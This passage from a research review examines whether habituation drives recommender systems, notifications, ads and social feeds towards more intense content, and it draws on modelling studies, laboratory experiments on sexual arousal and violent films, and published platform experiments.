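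Short tests favor escalation if users judge intensity against the level they are used to, called their adaptation level. To people used to an intensity of 50, a rise to 60 feels like a gain of 10 and a cut to 40 feels like a loss of 10. Both feelings fade as people get used to the change. A team that runs a two-week test would therefore tend to approve the stronger version and reject the milder one, even if all three intensities would do equally well after several months. Repeated tests could then raise the intensity without the team discussing it, provided the team keeps proposing versions that differ in strength and ends each test before users adapt.

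### Creators who compete for attention

On a platform with millions of creators, content can escalate even if no single algorithm learns to escalate it. Creators try different videos and headlines, copy what drew an audience and drop what didn't. If viewers have got used to last month's pranks, a creator who goes slightly further gains viewers, and the others have to go further too or lose viewers.

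This route requires a shared audience in which viewers who get used to one creator's videos also become harder to impress with another's. Each creator then has less reason for restraint than a single supplier would. The creator who posts the most shocking prank keeps all the extra views, even though it makes everyone's next video seem duller. A platform that controlled all the content might prefer to escalate slowly or pause, but a creator who holds back loses viewers to others.

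The best large-scale evidence on this kind of competition concerns speed. In *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019) tracked the world's 50 most popular hashtags hour by hour in a set of 43 billion tweets. The average time a hashtag stayed in the top 50 fell from 17.5 hours in 2013 to 11.9 hours in 2016. Hashtags rose and fell more steeply, but their peaks did not get higher. Turnover also sped up over the years for phrases in books, cinema tickets, Google searches and Reddit discussions, but it hardly changed for Wikipedia traffic and scientific citations.

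Their explanation includes a form of collective habituation. In a slightly simplified notation, the volume L of posts on a topic changes at the rate

p·L·(1 − k·Y − c·M)

where Y is the volume of recent posts on the same topic that people still remember, M is the volume on all other topics, and c is how strongly topics compete. The rates p and k describe how fast people produce and consume content. A new topic grows because people imitate each other, until the remembered posts make it boring and others take its place. For a single topic without competitors, doubling both p and k makes it rise and fall twice as fast with the same peak. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found that raising the two rates together was enough to reproduce the changes in the Twitter data.

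This is evidence that whole societies chase novelty, with or without a ranking algorithm. It doesn't show escalation, because a count of posts measures how popular a topic was, not whether the posts became milder or more lurid.

### Why use does not reveal what people value

All four routes can rely on measures of use, and people often use things more than they would like to. A party guest may finish a bowl of potato chips while hoping the host won't refill it, but a host who judges only by the empty bowl will refill it.

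Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, turn this into a model of a user with an impulsive and a reflective side. Each item on a platform has a probability p of triggering an impulse to see one more, which they call its moreishness. The reflective side gets an average value v from each item while it is interested, and it stays interested after each item with probability q. Every item also costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. Once her interest has ended, she can leave only when an item fails to trigger the impulse. The expected number of items in a session is

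1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and her expected net benefit is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, she doesn't open the app. The table gives some results for v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Not moreish (p = 0, q = 0.9) | 10 | 5 |
| Very moreish (p = 0.8, q = 0.9) | 14 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer (p = 0, q = 0.93) | about 14 | about 7 |
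| Even more moreish (p = 0.85, q = 0.9) | 0, the user stays away | 0 |

A company that measures only session length can't tell the second row from the third. If it gradually makes its content more moreish, sessions lengthen from 10 items to nearly 15, and then the user quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the user's quitting to going "cold turkey". The platform in their model is trying to make its users happy, so the problem doesn't depend on greed. They don't consider all moreish content bad. If content also becomes more enjoyable as it becomes more moreish, the change can help the user up to a point and harm her beyond it.

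The basic model doesn't include habituation from one session to the next, but it shows how a score could fail to register it. The formula for session length doesn't contain v, so if a user enjoys each item less every month while p and q stay the same, her sessions stay the same length until she stops coming. The second link of the argument, that the score registers the fading, would fail for such a user, and the platform would have no signal to escalate. If habituation instead weakened the impulse, her sessions would get shorter, and a platform could then restore their length with stronger content.

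### Extreme rankings without habituation

A feed can also grow more extreme without anyone getting bored. People with extreme views tend to like and share more than moderates do, so a ranking that rewards likes and shares gives them extra influence over what everyone sees.

D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2025) modeled this process in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. Users and news items each have a position from −2 (extreme left) to 2 (extreme right). Users are more likely to click on items near the top of the list and on items that match their views. Each click adds 1 point to an item's popularity, and a like or share adds a bonus. With full personalization, the left-wing, centrist and right-wing groups each get a ranking based only on their own behavior. Users' tastes and responses don't change in the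 model.

They first measured these tendencies in 432 people, using lists of ten articles in random order. Moving an article up one place made a click about 9 percent more likely. About half of the people with extreme views said they would like or share the article they had read, compared with 30 to 40 percent of the others.

A second experiment, with 1,534 people, updated the rankings after each participant. One version counted only clicks and showed everyone the same list. The other used separate rankings and added 100 points for a like or share. In the second version, left-wing and right-wing participants clicked about 20 percent more on extreme articles from their own side. For right-wing participants, extreme-right articles rose from an average position of 7.7 to 3.2. Centrists' choices did not change significantly.

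Each participant saw one list on each of four topics and clicked on one article per list. No one had time to get used to mild articles on immigration and want stronger ones, so habituation is a poor explanation for the result. The experiment is limited as evidence about real platforms because a bonus of 100 is very large, and because the bonus and the personalization were changed together. In simulations, D'Ignazi and colleagues found that personalization mainly drove the two sides apart, while the bonus promoted extreme content.

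Either mechanism could therefore produce a log in which a feed becomes more extreme. Holding the dose constant, which would distinguish habituation from growing interest, can also distinguish these two mechanisms. If a platform keeps the intensity of some users' feeds steady for several weeks, habituating users should respond less over that time, and their response should recover after a break. If unequal engagement is responsible, their response should stay level, because the users haven't changed.

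Comparing newcomers with long-standing users would also help tell these explanations apart. A popularity ranking shows a newcomer the same extreme items as everyone else in her group. If users habituate, though, she should respond best to a milder feed than a long-standing user with the same views. A platform could also remove the bonus for likes and shares. This should reverse much of the drift if a vocal minority is causing it, but less if the cause is habituation, because bored viewers would still click on stronger items.

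Unequal engagement also can't make a system more extreme if the system learns from only one person's responses. It could do so in a system trained on everybody's feedback, where the people who engage most have more influence.

### Whether a longer horizon helps

One proposed remedy is to train systems on long-term results, so that the reward reflects the later negative effects of a strong stimulus. Others recommend having systems optimize only for immediate results, so that they aren't rewarded for changing people.

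The case against long horizons has three parts. First, a system can't learn a ten-step method of influence if its training counts only five steps. Second, influence often lowers reward at first, as with Bob, and a longer horizon leaves more time to make up the loss. Third, the incentive to influence the user doesn't disappear as the horizon grows. Carroll and colleagues (2024) prove this for a simple case in which a user can move permanently from one set of preferences to another. If the new preferences allow a higher average reward than the old ones, a system that adds up the user's reactions will do best by changing her, provided the horizon is long enough.

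One argument for long horizons, which count later effects as well as immediate ones, is that they discourage clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click today but reduces trust later, so a system that counts only today's click will choose it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons, according to Carroll and colleagues (2024), but they conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence users.

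A system has more reason to plan ahead when its users can leave. Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement*, model an app in which each item brings some revenue and raises or lowers the user's satisfaction. Satisfied users are more likely to stay, and those who have left are harder to engage again. When users who leave are less likely to return, the app usually earns less, but its best policy may be to invest more in satisfaction, and people may end up using it more. An app that people need for work has less reason to invest in satisfaction, since they will come back anyway.

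Both sides can be right, because a longer horizon makes a system account only for later effects that change its score. These include a user leaving out of boredom, but not a user who keeps scrolling without enjoyment. With habituation, a longer horizon may encourage escalation or discourage it. In the worked example, it would replace the short-sighted system's constant maximum intensity with slow escalation, or with rest if the system could offer days off.

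Long-term harms are also hard to learn. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, 2019) studies a recommender that can serve "chocolate", which is engaging now but slowly lowers satisfaction, or "kale", which is less engaging now but slowly raises it. With perfect information, the best long-term policy serves kale to dissatisfied users and chocolate to satisfied ones. But one recommendation makes very little difference to satisfaction, and the effects of a policy can take 10,000 to 100,000 steps to build up. When Mladenov and colleagues added noise to the simulation, the learning algorithm could hardly tell the two options apart except at the highest levels of satisfaction.

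One remedy is to make the system keep to one kind of item for a while, so that the item's effects add up and become easier to detect. Without something like this, a system designed to maximize long-term reward may still learn the immediate gain from a stronger stimulus and miss the slow loss that follows.

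## Laboratory experiments on repetition, variety and intensity

The argument for escalation depends on the assumption that people whose response has faded will react more to something newer or stronger, or will choose it. People may react more to something without choosing it, since they often turn down what they would enjoy more. Some of the best-known experiments also don't separate the effects of novelty from those of intensity.

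The fading is easy to produce in experiments. Curmei and colleagues also cite one in which people's happiness with a painting fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale over three 15-second viewings. Slower declines are often smaller. For example, students who chose a sticker and attached it to an everyday object were 4.5 points less happy with it three days later.

### Recovery without a stronger stimulus

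In 2008 the marketing researchers Nelson and Meyvis reported that people rate an enjoyable experience more highly if something interrupts it. Nelson, Meyvis and Galak then tested this with television in six studies, published in 2009 as *Enhancing the Television‐Viewing Experience through Commercial Interruptions*. The Maclean's article *Commercials make TV more enjoyable* describes one of them. Eighty-seven students watched an episode of the sitcom *Taxi*, half of them with commercials and half without, and then compared it with another sitcom, *Happy Days*. Those who saw the commercials preferred *Taxi*, and the others preferred *Happy Days*.

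The quality of the commercials made no difference, and other kinds of interruption also worked. The benefit disappeared for people who are less likely to adapt and for programs that people don't adapt to. This is good evidence that the breaks worked by disrupting adaptation. Breaks also made an unpleasant experience worse. People listening to a vacuum cleaner found the noise more annoying after a pause.

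A dull commercial could therefore restore viewers' enjoyment of an unchanged program. Yet people said they would rather avoid the commercials, so they would have chosen the version they enjoyed less. A platform that let viewers vote on commercial breaks would probably remove the breaks.

Recovery may not require a break. *Variety Amnesia* (Galak, Redden and Kruger, 2009) reports a pilot study and two experiments, using three kinds of stimuli, and finds that people recover from satiation faster if they recall the variety of other things they have consumed. Someone sick of a favorite song, for example, can think about the other songs she has heard since (*How consumers continue enjoying their favorite experiences*, 2009). People rarely do this unprompted, a failure the researchers call variety amnesia. The same research includes the listeners who were still tired of an overplayed chorus after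 three weeks, so a slow recovery doesn't prove that a person needs new material.

The value of variety also depends on pace. In three experiments reported in *Is variety the spice of life?* (Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein, 2011), people who consumed continuously preferred a mix of stimuli to repeating a single one, even one they liked better. When the researchers slowed consumption, the preference reversed. People underestimated how much pace mattered. A feed that plays clips back to back may therefore create some of the demand for variety that it satisfies.

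### New material of similar strength

Experiments on sexual arousal are especially useful here because researchers can measure a bodily response as well as ask people how they feel. In *The Habituation of Sexual Responses in Men and Women*, Dawson (2012) showed 20 men and 20 women the same one-minute erotic clip nine times, then two new clips, then the original twice more. The three clips showed similar activities with different actors, and each served as the repeated clip for some participants, so the new clips were not more intense than the repeated one.

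Genital responses and self-reported arousal both fell over the nine showings and rose again with the new clips. Dawson reports that the decline accounted for 23% of the variation in genital response, and for 53% of the variation in self-reported arousal in men and 40% in women. For the rebound, she reports 55% for genital response and 83% for self-reported arousal, but the formula that reproduces her other figures gives only about 9% and 28% from the same test results. The rebound is statistically significant either way.

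Participants responded more strongly to the new clips, but their response to the original clip stayed low when it returned, so there was no dishabituation. Koukounas and Over found dishabituation in men in *Changes in the magnitude of the eyeblink startle response during habituation* (2000). Dawson suggests that such earlier results may reflect arousal left over from the new clips, because her own participants had up to five minutes to calm down before the original returned.

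In a second experiment, with 18 men and 18 women, Dawson replaced the repeated clip with nine slightly different ones showing the same couple in various positions. Genital responses fell again, but self-reported arousal did not decline significantly. Small variations at a constant intensity were enough to sustain reported arousal, at least over nine minutes of film.

Attention may explain part of these results. Participants said they paid less attention as the clip repeated, and both the decline and the rebound disappeared once Dawson adjusted for this. But people may also pay less attention because they are no longer aroused. Nine participants reported steady attention throughout the first experiment, and their genital responses still declined.

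Other experiments have produced less consistent results. According to Dawson's review, women in one experiment still had about 85 percent of their original genital response after 18 showings. In another, *Habituation of female sexual arousal to slides and film* (1995), women's responses to a film barely declined over 21 showings. In a third, men's genital responses grew with repetition even though their reported arousal fell.

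Recovery through novelty can be more extreme in animals. A ram that has stopped mating with one ewe will start again with another, and can continue through at least 12 ewes. The later ewes don't have to be more attractive than the first. *The Habituation of Sexual Arousal* (O'Donohue and Geer, 1985) mentions one such experiment that ended because the researchers were tired of moving the sheep. Prairie voles, which form lasting pairs, were slightly more likely to mate with a familiar partner than with new ones.

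### Starting with a stronger stimulus

O'Donohue and Geer's own experiment varied intensity and variety separately. They divided 40 men into four groups. Two groups saw a single slide repeatedly, and two saw five slides in rotation. In each pair, one group saw pictures of a nude or partly nude model, and the other saw pictures of couples having sex. Other students had rated the pictures of models as moderately erotic and those of couples as highly erotic. Each man saw up to 27 one-minute presentations.

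Rotation slowed the decline in both genital response and self-reported arousal, although the effects were small, at 0.055 and 0.042 on the same scale as Dawson's. Stronger slides produced larger genital responses, with an effect of 0.153, but the rate at which those responses faded did not differ significantly. Self-reported arousal started higher with the stronger slides and then fell more.

Thompson and Spencer held that strong stimuli lose their effect slowly, while Redden suggests they lose it quickly. The men's self-reports support Redden, and their genital responses support neither view. If felt arousal behaves this way more generally, a supplier who starts at high intensity gains an early advantage that shrinks with repetition. But each man saw slides of only one intensity, so the experiment can't show whether stronger slides would have revived the response of men who had tired of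 the milder ones, or for how long.

### Repetition that raises liking

Repetition sometimes makes people like something more. Curmei and colleagues describe a person who attended a course at Oregon State University in 1968 covered from head to foot in a black bag. The other students were hostile at first but later became friendly. A review of about 200 studies supports this mere-exposure effect. In an experiment with pictures of invented products, each additional viewing raised people's rating of a product's proportions by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain was only 0.03 points.

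These results conflict less with the evidence on satiation than they seem to. Much research on mere exposure starts with things that mean nothing to the participants, such as Japanese characters shown to people who can't read them, while experiments on satiation usually start with something people already enjoy. A listener might need several hearings to like an odd new song and then tire of it after fifty.

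Around 1970, the psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed a theory in which repetition can either increase or decrease pleasure. In his account, pleasure rises with the novelty, complexity and intensity of a stimulus up to a moderate level and then falls, forming an upside-down U. Repetition makes a stimulus less novel, so a bewildering piece of music should become more pleasant as it grows familiar, while a simple jingle should become less pleasant.

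Berlyne's theory gives a supplier some reason to offer a bored listener more stimulation, but not the most extreme thing available. Either greater intensity or a different jingle of the same intensity could make up for the lost novelty. The theory predicts the gradual climb described earlier only if the level of stimulation listeners like best rises with experience.

### Weeks of exposure and what people choose next

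Over longer periods, new material may become less effective at restoring a response. In an experiment by Howard and colleagues, published in 1971, 23 male students could choose between non-erotic material and pornographic films, photographs and texts during 15 sessions over three weeks. Zillmann (1986), in *Effects of Prolonged Consumption of Pornography*, reports that their interest in the films faded quickly. After the tenth session the researchers replaced the pornography with new items, but interest did not return to its original level. The students' erections in response to a test film also became weaker, but this response had partly recovered eight weeks later.

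Zillmann doubts that the students were as bored as they seemed. They may have run out of films, and since they recorded their own choices, they may not have wanted to look too eager. Running out of films can't explain the weak reaction to the replacements, though not wanting to look eager might. He accepts that the decline in bodily response was real.

Zillmann and his colleague Bryant later controlled exposure more strictly. Over six weekly sessions, men and women watched 36 films that were all pornographic, half pornographic and half innocuous, or all innocuous. A week later, the researchers showed them more films and measured their blood pressure. Heavy exposure weakened the response to films of common sexual activities and, to some degree, to milder films. It did not weaken the response to films of sadomasochism and bestiality.

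Zillmann and Bryant's experiment helps show how far adaptation spreads from one stimulus to another, which the formal models left open. In Dawson's laboratory, a new clip of the same kind restored the response within a single session. In Zillmann and Bryant's experiment, however, a new film of the same kind produced a weaker response after six weeks of films than it otherwise would have, which suggests that people had become used to the kind as a whole. Switching between examples of the same kind may therefore stop working well after a while.

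In 1986 Zillmann and Bryant tested what people would choose to watch. Participants again attended six weekly sessions, this time watching an hour of either common, nonviolent pornography or innocuous material. Two weeks after the last session, a researcher announced a delay and offered each participant a choice of videocassettes to watch. These included ordinary films, common pornography, and pornography featuring bondage, sadomasochism or bestiality. The researchers secretly recorded what people watched. Those who had watched common pornography in the sessions showed almost no interest in more of it. The men turned almost entirely to the less common kinds, and the women did so to a much smaller degree.

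The experiment is strong evidence that long exposure can change what people choose, but weaker evidence that they wanted greater intensity, because the less common material was both newer and more extreme. Zillmann names satisfied curiosity as one cause of the shift and habituation as another. Including unfamiliar but mild erotica in the collection could have helped separate the two. The sample may also have favored a shift, since many of the people recruited outside the university withdrew when they learned what the research involved. Participants chose during one short wait, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have moved on to something still more extreme a month later.

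### Whether pornography users escalate

Zillmann predicted that consumers of pornography would generally advance to extreme material, then perhaps reach a dead end and return to earlier favorites. Researchers call the first part the content progression thesis. In *Testing the content progression thesis*, Landripet, Buško and Štulhofer (2019) followed 248 boys from high schools in and around Zagreb for two years, starting at an average age of 16. Up to five times, the boys reported how often they used pornography and whether the kind they usually watched showed someone who seemed coerced, or someone suffering or in pain.

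The boys' pornography use increased slightly over the two years, but their preference for violent or coercive material declined slightly. In the first survey 8.1 percent reported this preference, compared with 4.6 percent in the fourth, the lowest figure in the study. Boys whose use grew faster did not develop a stronger preference for such material. Landripet and colleagues also cite an analysis of a decade of videos on PornHub, a large pornography site, which found no consistent rise in violent content.

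The preference for violent material declined less among boys who used pornography more at the start, with a correlation of 0.40, which fits the escalation thesis a little better. The sample was too small to examine very heavy users separately, and two years may be too short to detect escalation. The survey also covered only violence and coercion, so it would have missed a move towards other extreme material. The results are evidence against a general tendency to escalate among teenage boys, but they do not rule out escalation in a small group.

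People with problematic use do describe escalation. *Clarifying and extending our understanding of problematic pornography use* includes accounts of it, one from a 27-year-old man who recalled that "very tame pictures would suffice in the past" and now sought out extreme genres. Most of the treatment-seeking men interviewed for *Online Sex Addiction* also reported some form of tolerance, though three reported none. For many, this meant spending more time, with sessions growing from one hour to more than eight, and some also moved to more intense material.

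A brain-imaging experiment suggests why this group might differ. In *Novelty, conditioning and attentional bias to sexual rewards*, activity in one brain region declined more steeply over repeated sexual images in people with compulsive sexual behavior than in healthy volunteers, though the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Faster habituation could lead people to look for new material, or it could be a result of years of heavy use. Interviews with people in treatment also underrepresent those whose use stayed the same or declined, because they are less likely to seek help.

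A recent survey illustrates how much depends on the definition of escalation. De Roos and Willkomm (2026), in *Crossing the Line*, asked 228 men how often they watched various categories and how arousing they found them, each on a scale from 0 to 4. They calculated an escalation score as

frequency × (4 − arousal)

On De Roos and Willkomm's measure of escalation, a man scores 16 if he constantly watches a category that doesn't arouse him at all. A man who has moved from mild to extreme material and finds it very arousing scores 0 for that material, even though he is the clearest case of escalation in the ordinary sense. They found that escalation by this measure was disproportionately common in extreme and niche categories. They acknowledge that curiosity could produce the same pattern, and that a real test would have to follow people over time.

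### Violent films and fading distress

Zillmann describes an experiment in which the psychologist Linz showed men five violent films, including *The Texas Chainsaw Massacre*, one a day. Linz varied the order so that the film some men saw first was the one others saw last. Men who saw a film after four similar ones found it less disturbing and less violent than men who saw it first.

The men in Linz's experiment became less distressed by the violence, but the experiment doesn't show that they wanted more of it. Fading distress removes a reason to avoid something, rather than giving a person a reason to look for something else, as fading pleasure does. A viewer who no longer flinches at a stabbing may be able to sit through a more gruesome film without needing one. Five days of self-reports are also weak evidence of lasting change.

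A ranking algorithm could still respond in the same way to fading enjoyment and fading repulsion. If viewers used to switch off violent videos after ten seconds and now watch to the end, the videos' scores rise, and the algorithm shows more of them. The feed would become more violent even though nobody had grown bored with mild videos. Repulsion can fade separately from enjoyment, as it did for Zillmann and Bryant's participants, who were less repelled by common pornography after long exposure but didn't enjoy it more.

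### Why recovery does not imply a need for more

There is strong evidence for the first step of the argument, that responses fade with repetition, when pleasant stimuli are repeated in quick succession. The evidence is more mixed when the repetition is spread over days or weeks. In some of the experiments Dawson reviews, men's responses to repeated erotic stories fell further from session to session, as the weakened responses in Howard's and Zillmann's experiments would suggest. But in another experiment, 24 men watched erotic films of matched content in five sessions at least a day apart, and their responses did not decline across sessions. None of these experiments tested compliments or conversations, so habituation to chatbots needs to be tested separately, in trials over several weeks.

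Even where the first link holds, it doesn't show that viewers need rising intensity. Suppose a video with an intensity of 50 first produces a response of 50, the response falls to 20 with repetition, and a new video of the same intensity brings it back to 50. At least three kinds of viewer could produce this result. Anna gets used to each video separately, so new videos at 50 will please her indefinitely. Ben also gets used to the whole genre, but slowly. His response to the tenth new video will be 35, and a change of genre or a month away will restore it. Carla's standard rises with everything she watches, so only videos at 60, then 70, then 80 will keep her response up.

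A single switch to new material can't distinguish Anna, Ben and Carla's cases. An experiment could let people tire of one stimulus, then give some a new one of equal strength and others a stronger one, and repeat this over many rounds. For Anna, the equal replacement would keep working. For Ben, it would become less effective until he had a rest or a change of genre. For Carla, the stronger replacement's advantage over the equal one would grow each round, and it would have to keep getting stronger.

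Dawson's single session fits any of the three viewers. Zillmann and Bryant's first experiment fits Ben and, less securely, Carla, because the films that kept their effect were also more extreme. O'Donohue and Geer varied intensity but never raised it for any one person. So none of these experiments shows that people who have tired of one level of intensity need the next.

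## Experiments and usage data from notification, advertising and feed systems

Companies that run apps can observe how millions of people respond over months. A few have published what happened when users stopped responding to something, or when the company changed the score its system maximizes. These records can show whether a fading response affects a real system's score, and whether the company or its algorithm then supplies something newer or stronger.

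Studies of notifications and advertisements usually track how people's responses change over time, but not how intense the messages are. Studies of feeds usually measure the intensity of posts, but only at one point in time. Very few studies track both intensity and response for the same person.

### Reminders that lose their novelty

Duolingo reminds its learners to practice every day with messages written by its staff, which it used to pick at random. Its engineers suspected that a reminder works best on someone who has never seen it, and they confirmed this in the records of about 200 million reminders from a 34-day period. They judged a reminder by whether the learner then completed a lesson (within two hours, in the public version of the data). The second link of the argument therefore holds here, because reminders scored lower with learners who had already seen them.

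An ordinary bandit algorithm would have handled this badly, because it finds the best message and then keeps sending it. Two of the engineers, Yancey and Settles, described their solution in 2020. It works in three steps:

1. The algorithm gives each message a score s, which is how much more often learners complete a lesson after it than similar learners do after other messages.
2. It lowers the score for a learner who has seen the message recently.
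3. It picks a message for that learner, favoring those with high adjusted scores.

The adjusted score is

s − γ · 0.5^(d/h)

where d is the number of days since the learner last saw the message, γ is the penalty just after sending, and h is the number of days it takes the penalty to halve. Duolingo uses the same kind of curve to estimate how quickly people forget words. With invented numbers, a message with a score of 3, a penalty of 2 and a half-life of ten days drops to 1 when the learner has just seen it. It is back to 2 after ten days and 2.5 after twenty. A fresh message with a score of only 1.5 would beat it for the first four days.

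The new algorithm rotated among existing messages without making any of them stronger. It raised the number of daily users by 0.5 percent and the retention of new users by 2 percent. People, not the algorithm, noticed that messages lost their effect with repetition and added a penalty for repeating them to the formula.

Escalation could still happen through changes to the pool of messages. Duolingo tests new messages on a small number of learners and keeps the best ones, so if guilt-inducing messages kept performing best, the pool could become pushier over the years. The records cover only 34 days, which is too short to show whether that happens.

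### Ads and alerts that people learn to ignore

Ad blindness is advertisers' term for people's growing tendency to overlook ads. It is hard to measure because a group that sees more ads also has more to click on. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google separated the two effects. Google showed one group of search users a different selection of ads for about three months, then gave both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicking came from what the users had seen before.

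To get results before the three months were over, Google also gave the new selection to a fresh sample of users each day, for that day only, and compared them with the users who had been getting it all along. In ten tests that changed the number or ranking of ads, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly.

The curve resembles habituation but had a partly different cause. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) found in *Focus on the Long-Term* that people became less willing to click after seeing poor ads and more willing after seeing good ones. The researchers measured an ad's quality by its relevance and the page it led to. Simple habituation would not explain the increase in willingness to click. People seem to have learned what to expect from Google's ads and adjusted their attention accordingly.

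A short test can easily miss habituation. Suppose a company shows more ads and gets 6 percent more clicks in the first week, but over three months users become 8 percent less likely to click. Clicks end up at 1.06 × 0.92 of their original level, a drop of about 2.5 percent. The company would approve the change after a one-week test but reject it after a three-month test.

Google responded to its measurements by showing fewer and better ads. In 2011 it changed its ad auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click, and it later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this benefited both users and the business. Google could also have responded by making ads louder or more colorful, but their model doesn't cover changes to page design, whose effects they found much harder to predict. They also measured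 whole groups, so they can't tell whether most people clicked a little less or a few stopped clicking altogether.

Showing fewer ads does not always help. *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads* (Stanford Graduate School of Business) describes a two-month experiment in which a search engine moved 17 percent of its most prominent ads to the side of the page. Sahni and Zhang found that the affected users did not seem more satisfied and gradually used the search engine less. Some of the ads had apparently been useful to them.

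A notification system that counts only the immediate response will send every alert it can, because an unsent alert can't be opened. O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Should I send this notification?*, built a system for Twitter that also considers the next few days. In their model, the chance that a user opens an alert is the user's usual rate multiplied by a factor that depends on their streak, the number of alerts in a row they have just opened or ignored. A string of ignored alerts lowers this factor, so holding back an alert the user is unlikely to open can make them more likely to open the next one.

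The streaks don't prove that people habituate, because someone who ignores alerts on weekdays and opens them at weekends would produce the same pattern even if no alert affected her response to another. O'Brien and colleagues therefore tested several versions of the system, assuming in each that a different share of the pattern was causal. They compared these for 33 days with Twitter's existing system, which sent an alert only if the user seemed likely enough to open it. The table shows some of the changes relative to that system.

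| Policy | Alerts sent | Share opened | Daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything, with two more allowed per day | +25.0% | −15.5% | +0.50% |
| Plan ahead, assuming 20% is causal | −5.8% | +8.0% | +0.20% |
| Plan ahead, assuming 40% is causal | −13.1% | +14.5% | −0.34% |

O'Brien and colleagues favor the second policy, which improved on the existing system on every measure. But the first policy brought in more daily users and produced the most opened alerts, about 5.6 percent more than the existing system, compared with 1.7 percent more for the second. A company would have sent more alerts if it judged this test by daily users alone, but fewer if it judged by the share opened.

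The share may have been lower under the first policy because that policy sent weaker alerts that the existing system would have filtered out. The test may also have been too short to show the full harm of sending so many alerts. Few people turned off notifications altogether during the 33 days, and the differences between policies in how many did so were not statistically significant.

### What an engagement score promotes in a feed

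A feed can vary intensity much more than a reminder can, because a ranking algorithm can choose an angry post over a calm one on the same subject. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) cites earlier research in which sensational, moralizing, toxic and hostile posts received more engagement. The evidence for toxic posts includes a field experiment, so that link is more than a correlation.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's engagement-based feed with a chronological one. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten newest posts from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated posts from both lists in random order.

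Of the political posts that the algorithm chose, 62 percent expressed anger and 46 percent expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52 percent and 38 percent in the newest-first list. After reading the algorithm's choices, people felt worse about the other side by 0.17 standard deviations.

Milli and colleagues also asked participants whether they wanted to see more posts like each one. People slightly preferred the algorithm's posts overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political posts 0.18 standard deviations less than those in the newest-first list. A score based on clicks and likes therefore promoted some intense material that users said they didn't want.

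Milli and colleagues simulated a feed ranked by those answers instead. They gave each post 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly 20 posts each person had rated. The resulting feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and hostility.

However, the hostility fell almost entirely because the new ranking removed posts from the other side, including attacks on the reader's own side. It kept attacks on the other side. When the ranking broke ties in favor of posts without hostility, it matched people's stated preferences equally well and removed much more of the divisive material. A real platform could choose from a far larger pool than 20 posts, so the effects might differ.

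Milli and colleagues' experiment is good evidence for the third link, that a system can vary the intensity of what it supplies. It doesn't show escalation, because Twitter's algorithm may always have promoted angry posts to the same degree.

A company can also make a feed more heated by changing what the score counts. In January 2018 Facebook began to favor posts that led to what it called meaningful social interactions. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) estimates the effect by comparing people's feeds with a statistical forecast of what they would have contained without the change. The new ranking removed many non-political posts that got few reactions and came from businesses or other public pages. Political posts probably survived because people like to argue about them. In a user's log, this could look as if she had moved towards more controversial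 material because she was bored with the rest, even though the cause was a one-time change in the score.

### Emotional intensity over eight weeks

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment that measured emotional content over a longer period. William Brady and his colleagues built three feeds for the social network Bluesky and randomly assigned one to each of 2,000 Democrats and Republicans for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed the newest first. The third reduced the influence of extreme users by demoting toxic posts and people who post constantly, and by promoting posts likely to start a constructive discussion.

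The engagement feed showed about 37 percent more moral outrage and political content than the newest-first feed before the election, and nearly 80 percent more after it.

Escalation would widen the gap, but the election is a simpler explanation. People may have posted less about politics after the vote, while the algorithm kept finding the angriest posts that remained. The percentages also compare two feeds, so they don't show whether the engagement feed became more intense. If the newest-first feed contained 100 outraged posts before the election and 76 afterwards, an engagement feed with a constant 137 would produce the same percentages.

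The users' behavior gives little sign of habituation either. People with the engagement feed did not post, like or share significantly more or less than the others. After the election, people with the third feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. If users had come to need high levels of outrage, they should have found the calmer feed dull. Eight weeks may be too short for such a need to develop, though, and an average could hide a minority who developed it.

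The more direct test for habituation, holding the intensity of some people's feeds constant, may not need a platform's permission. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, developed a method that reorders a person's feed as it loads, and used it for ten days on X, formerly Twitter, to change the prominence of politically hostile posts. A longer experiment of this kind could keep the hostility of the feed steady for one group and raise it gradually for another.

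### Showing less to the heaviest viewers

In 2021, Kalimeris and colleagues at Facebook modeled what happens when a recommender and a user's tastes reinforce each other. The recommender in their model scores each item by how likely the user is to enjoy it, and shows high-scoring items more often. Each time the user sees an item, she comes to like that kind slightly more if she was already inclined to like it, and slightly less if she was inclined to dislike it.

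They prove that even a very weak drift of this sort never settles by itself. The chance that the user likes an item moves towards either 1 or 0, and her feed narrows to the kinds she already favored. The effect is strongest when the recommender shows almost only its top-scoring items. Someone with a slight initial taste for problematic content can likewise see more and more of it, even if it makes up a tiny share of what is available.

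The model therefore describes growing interest and not habituation, and it is open to Curmei and colleagues' objection to tastes that grow without limit.

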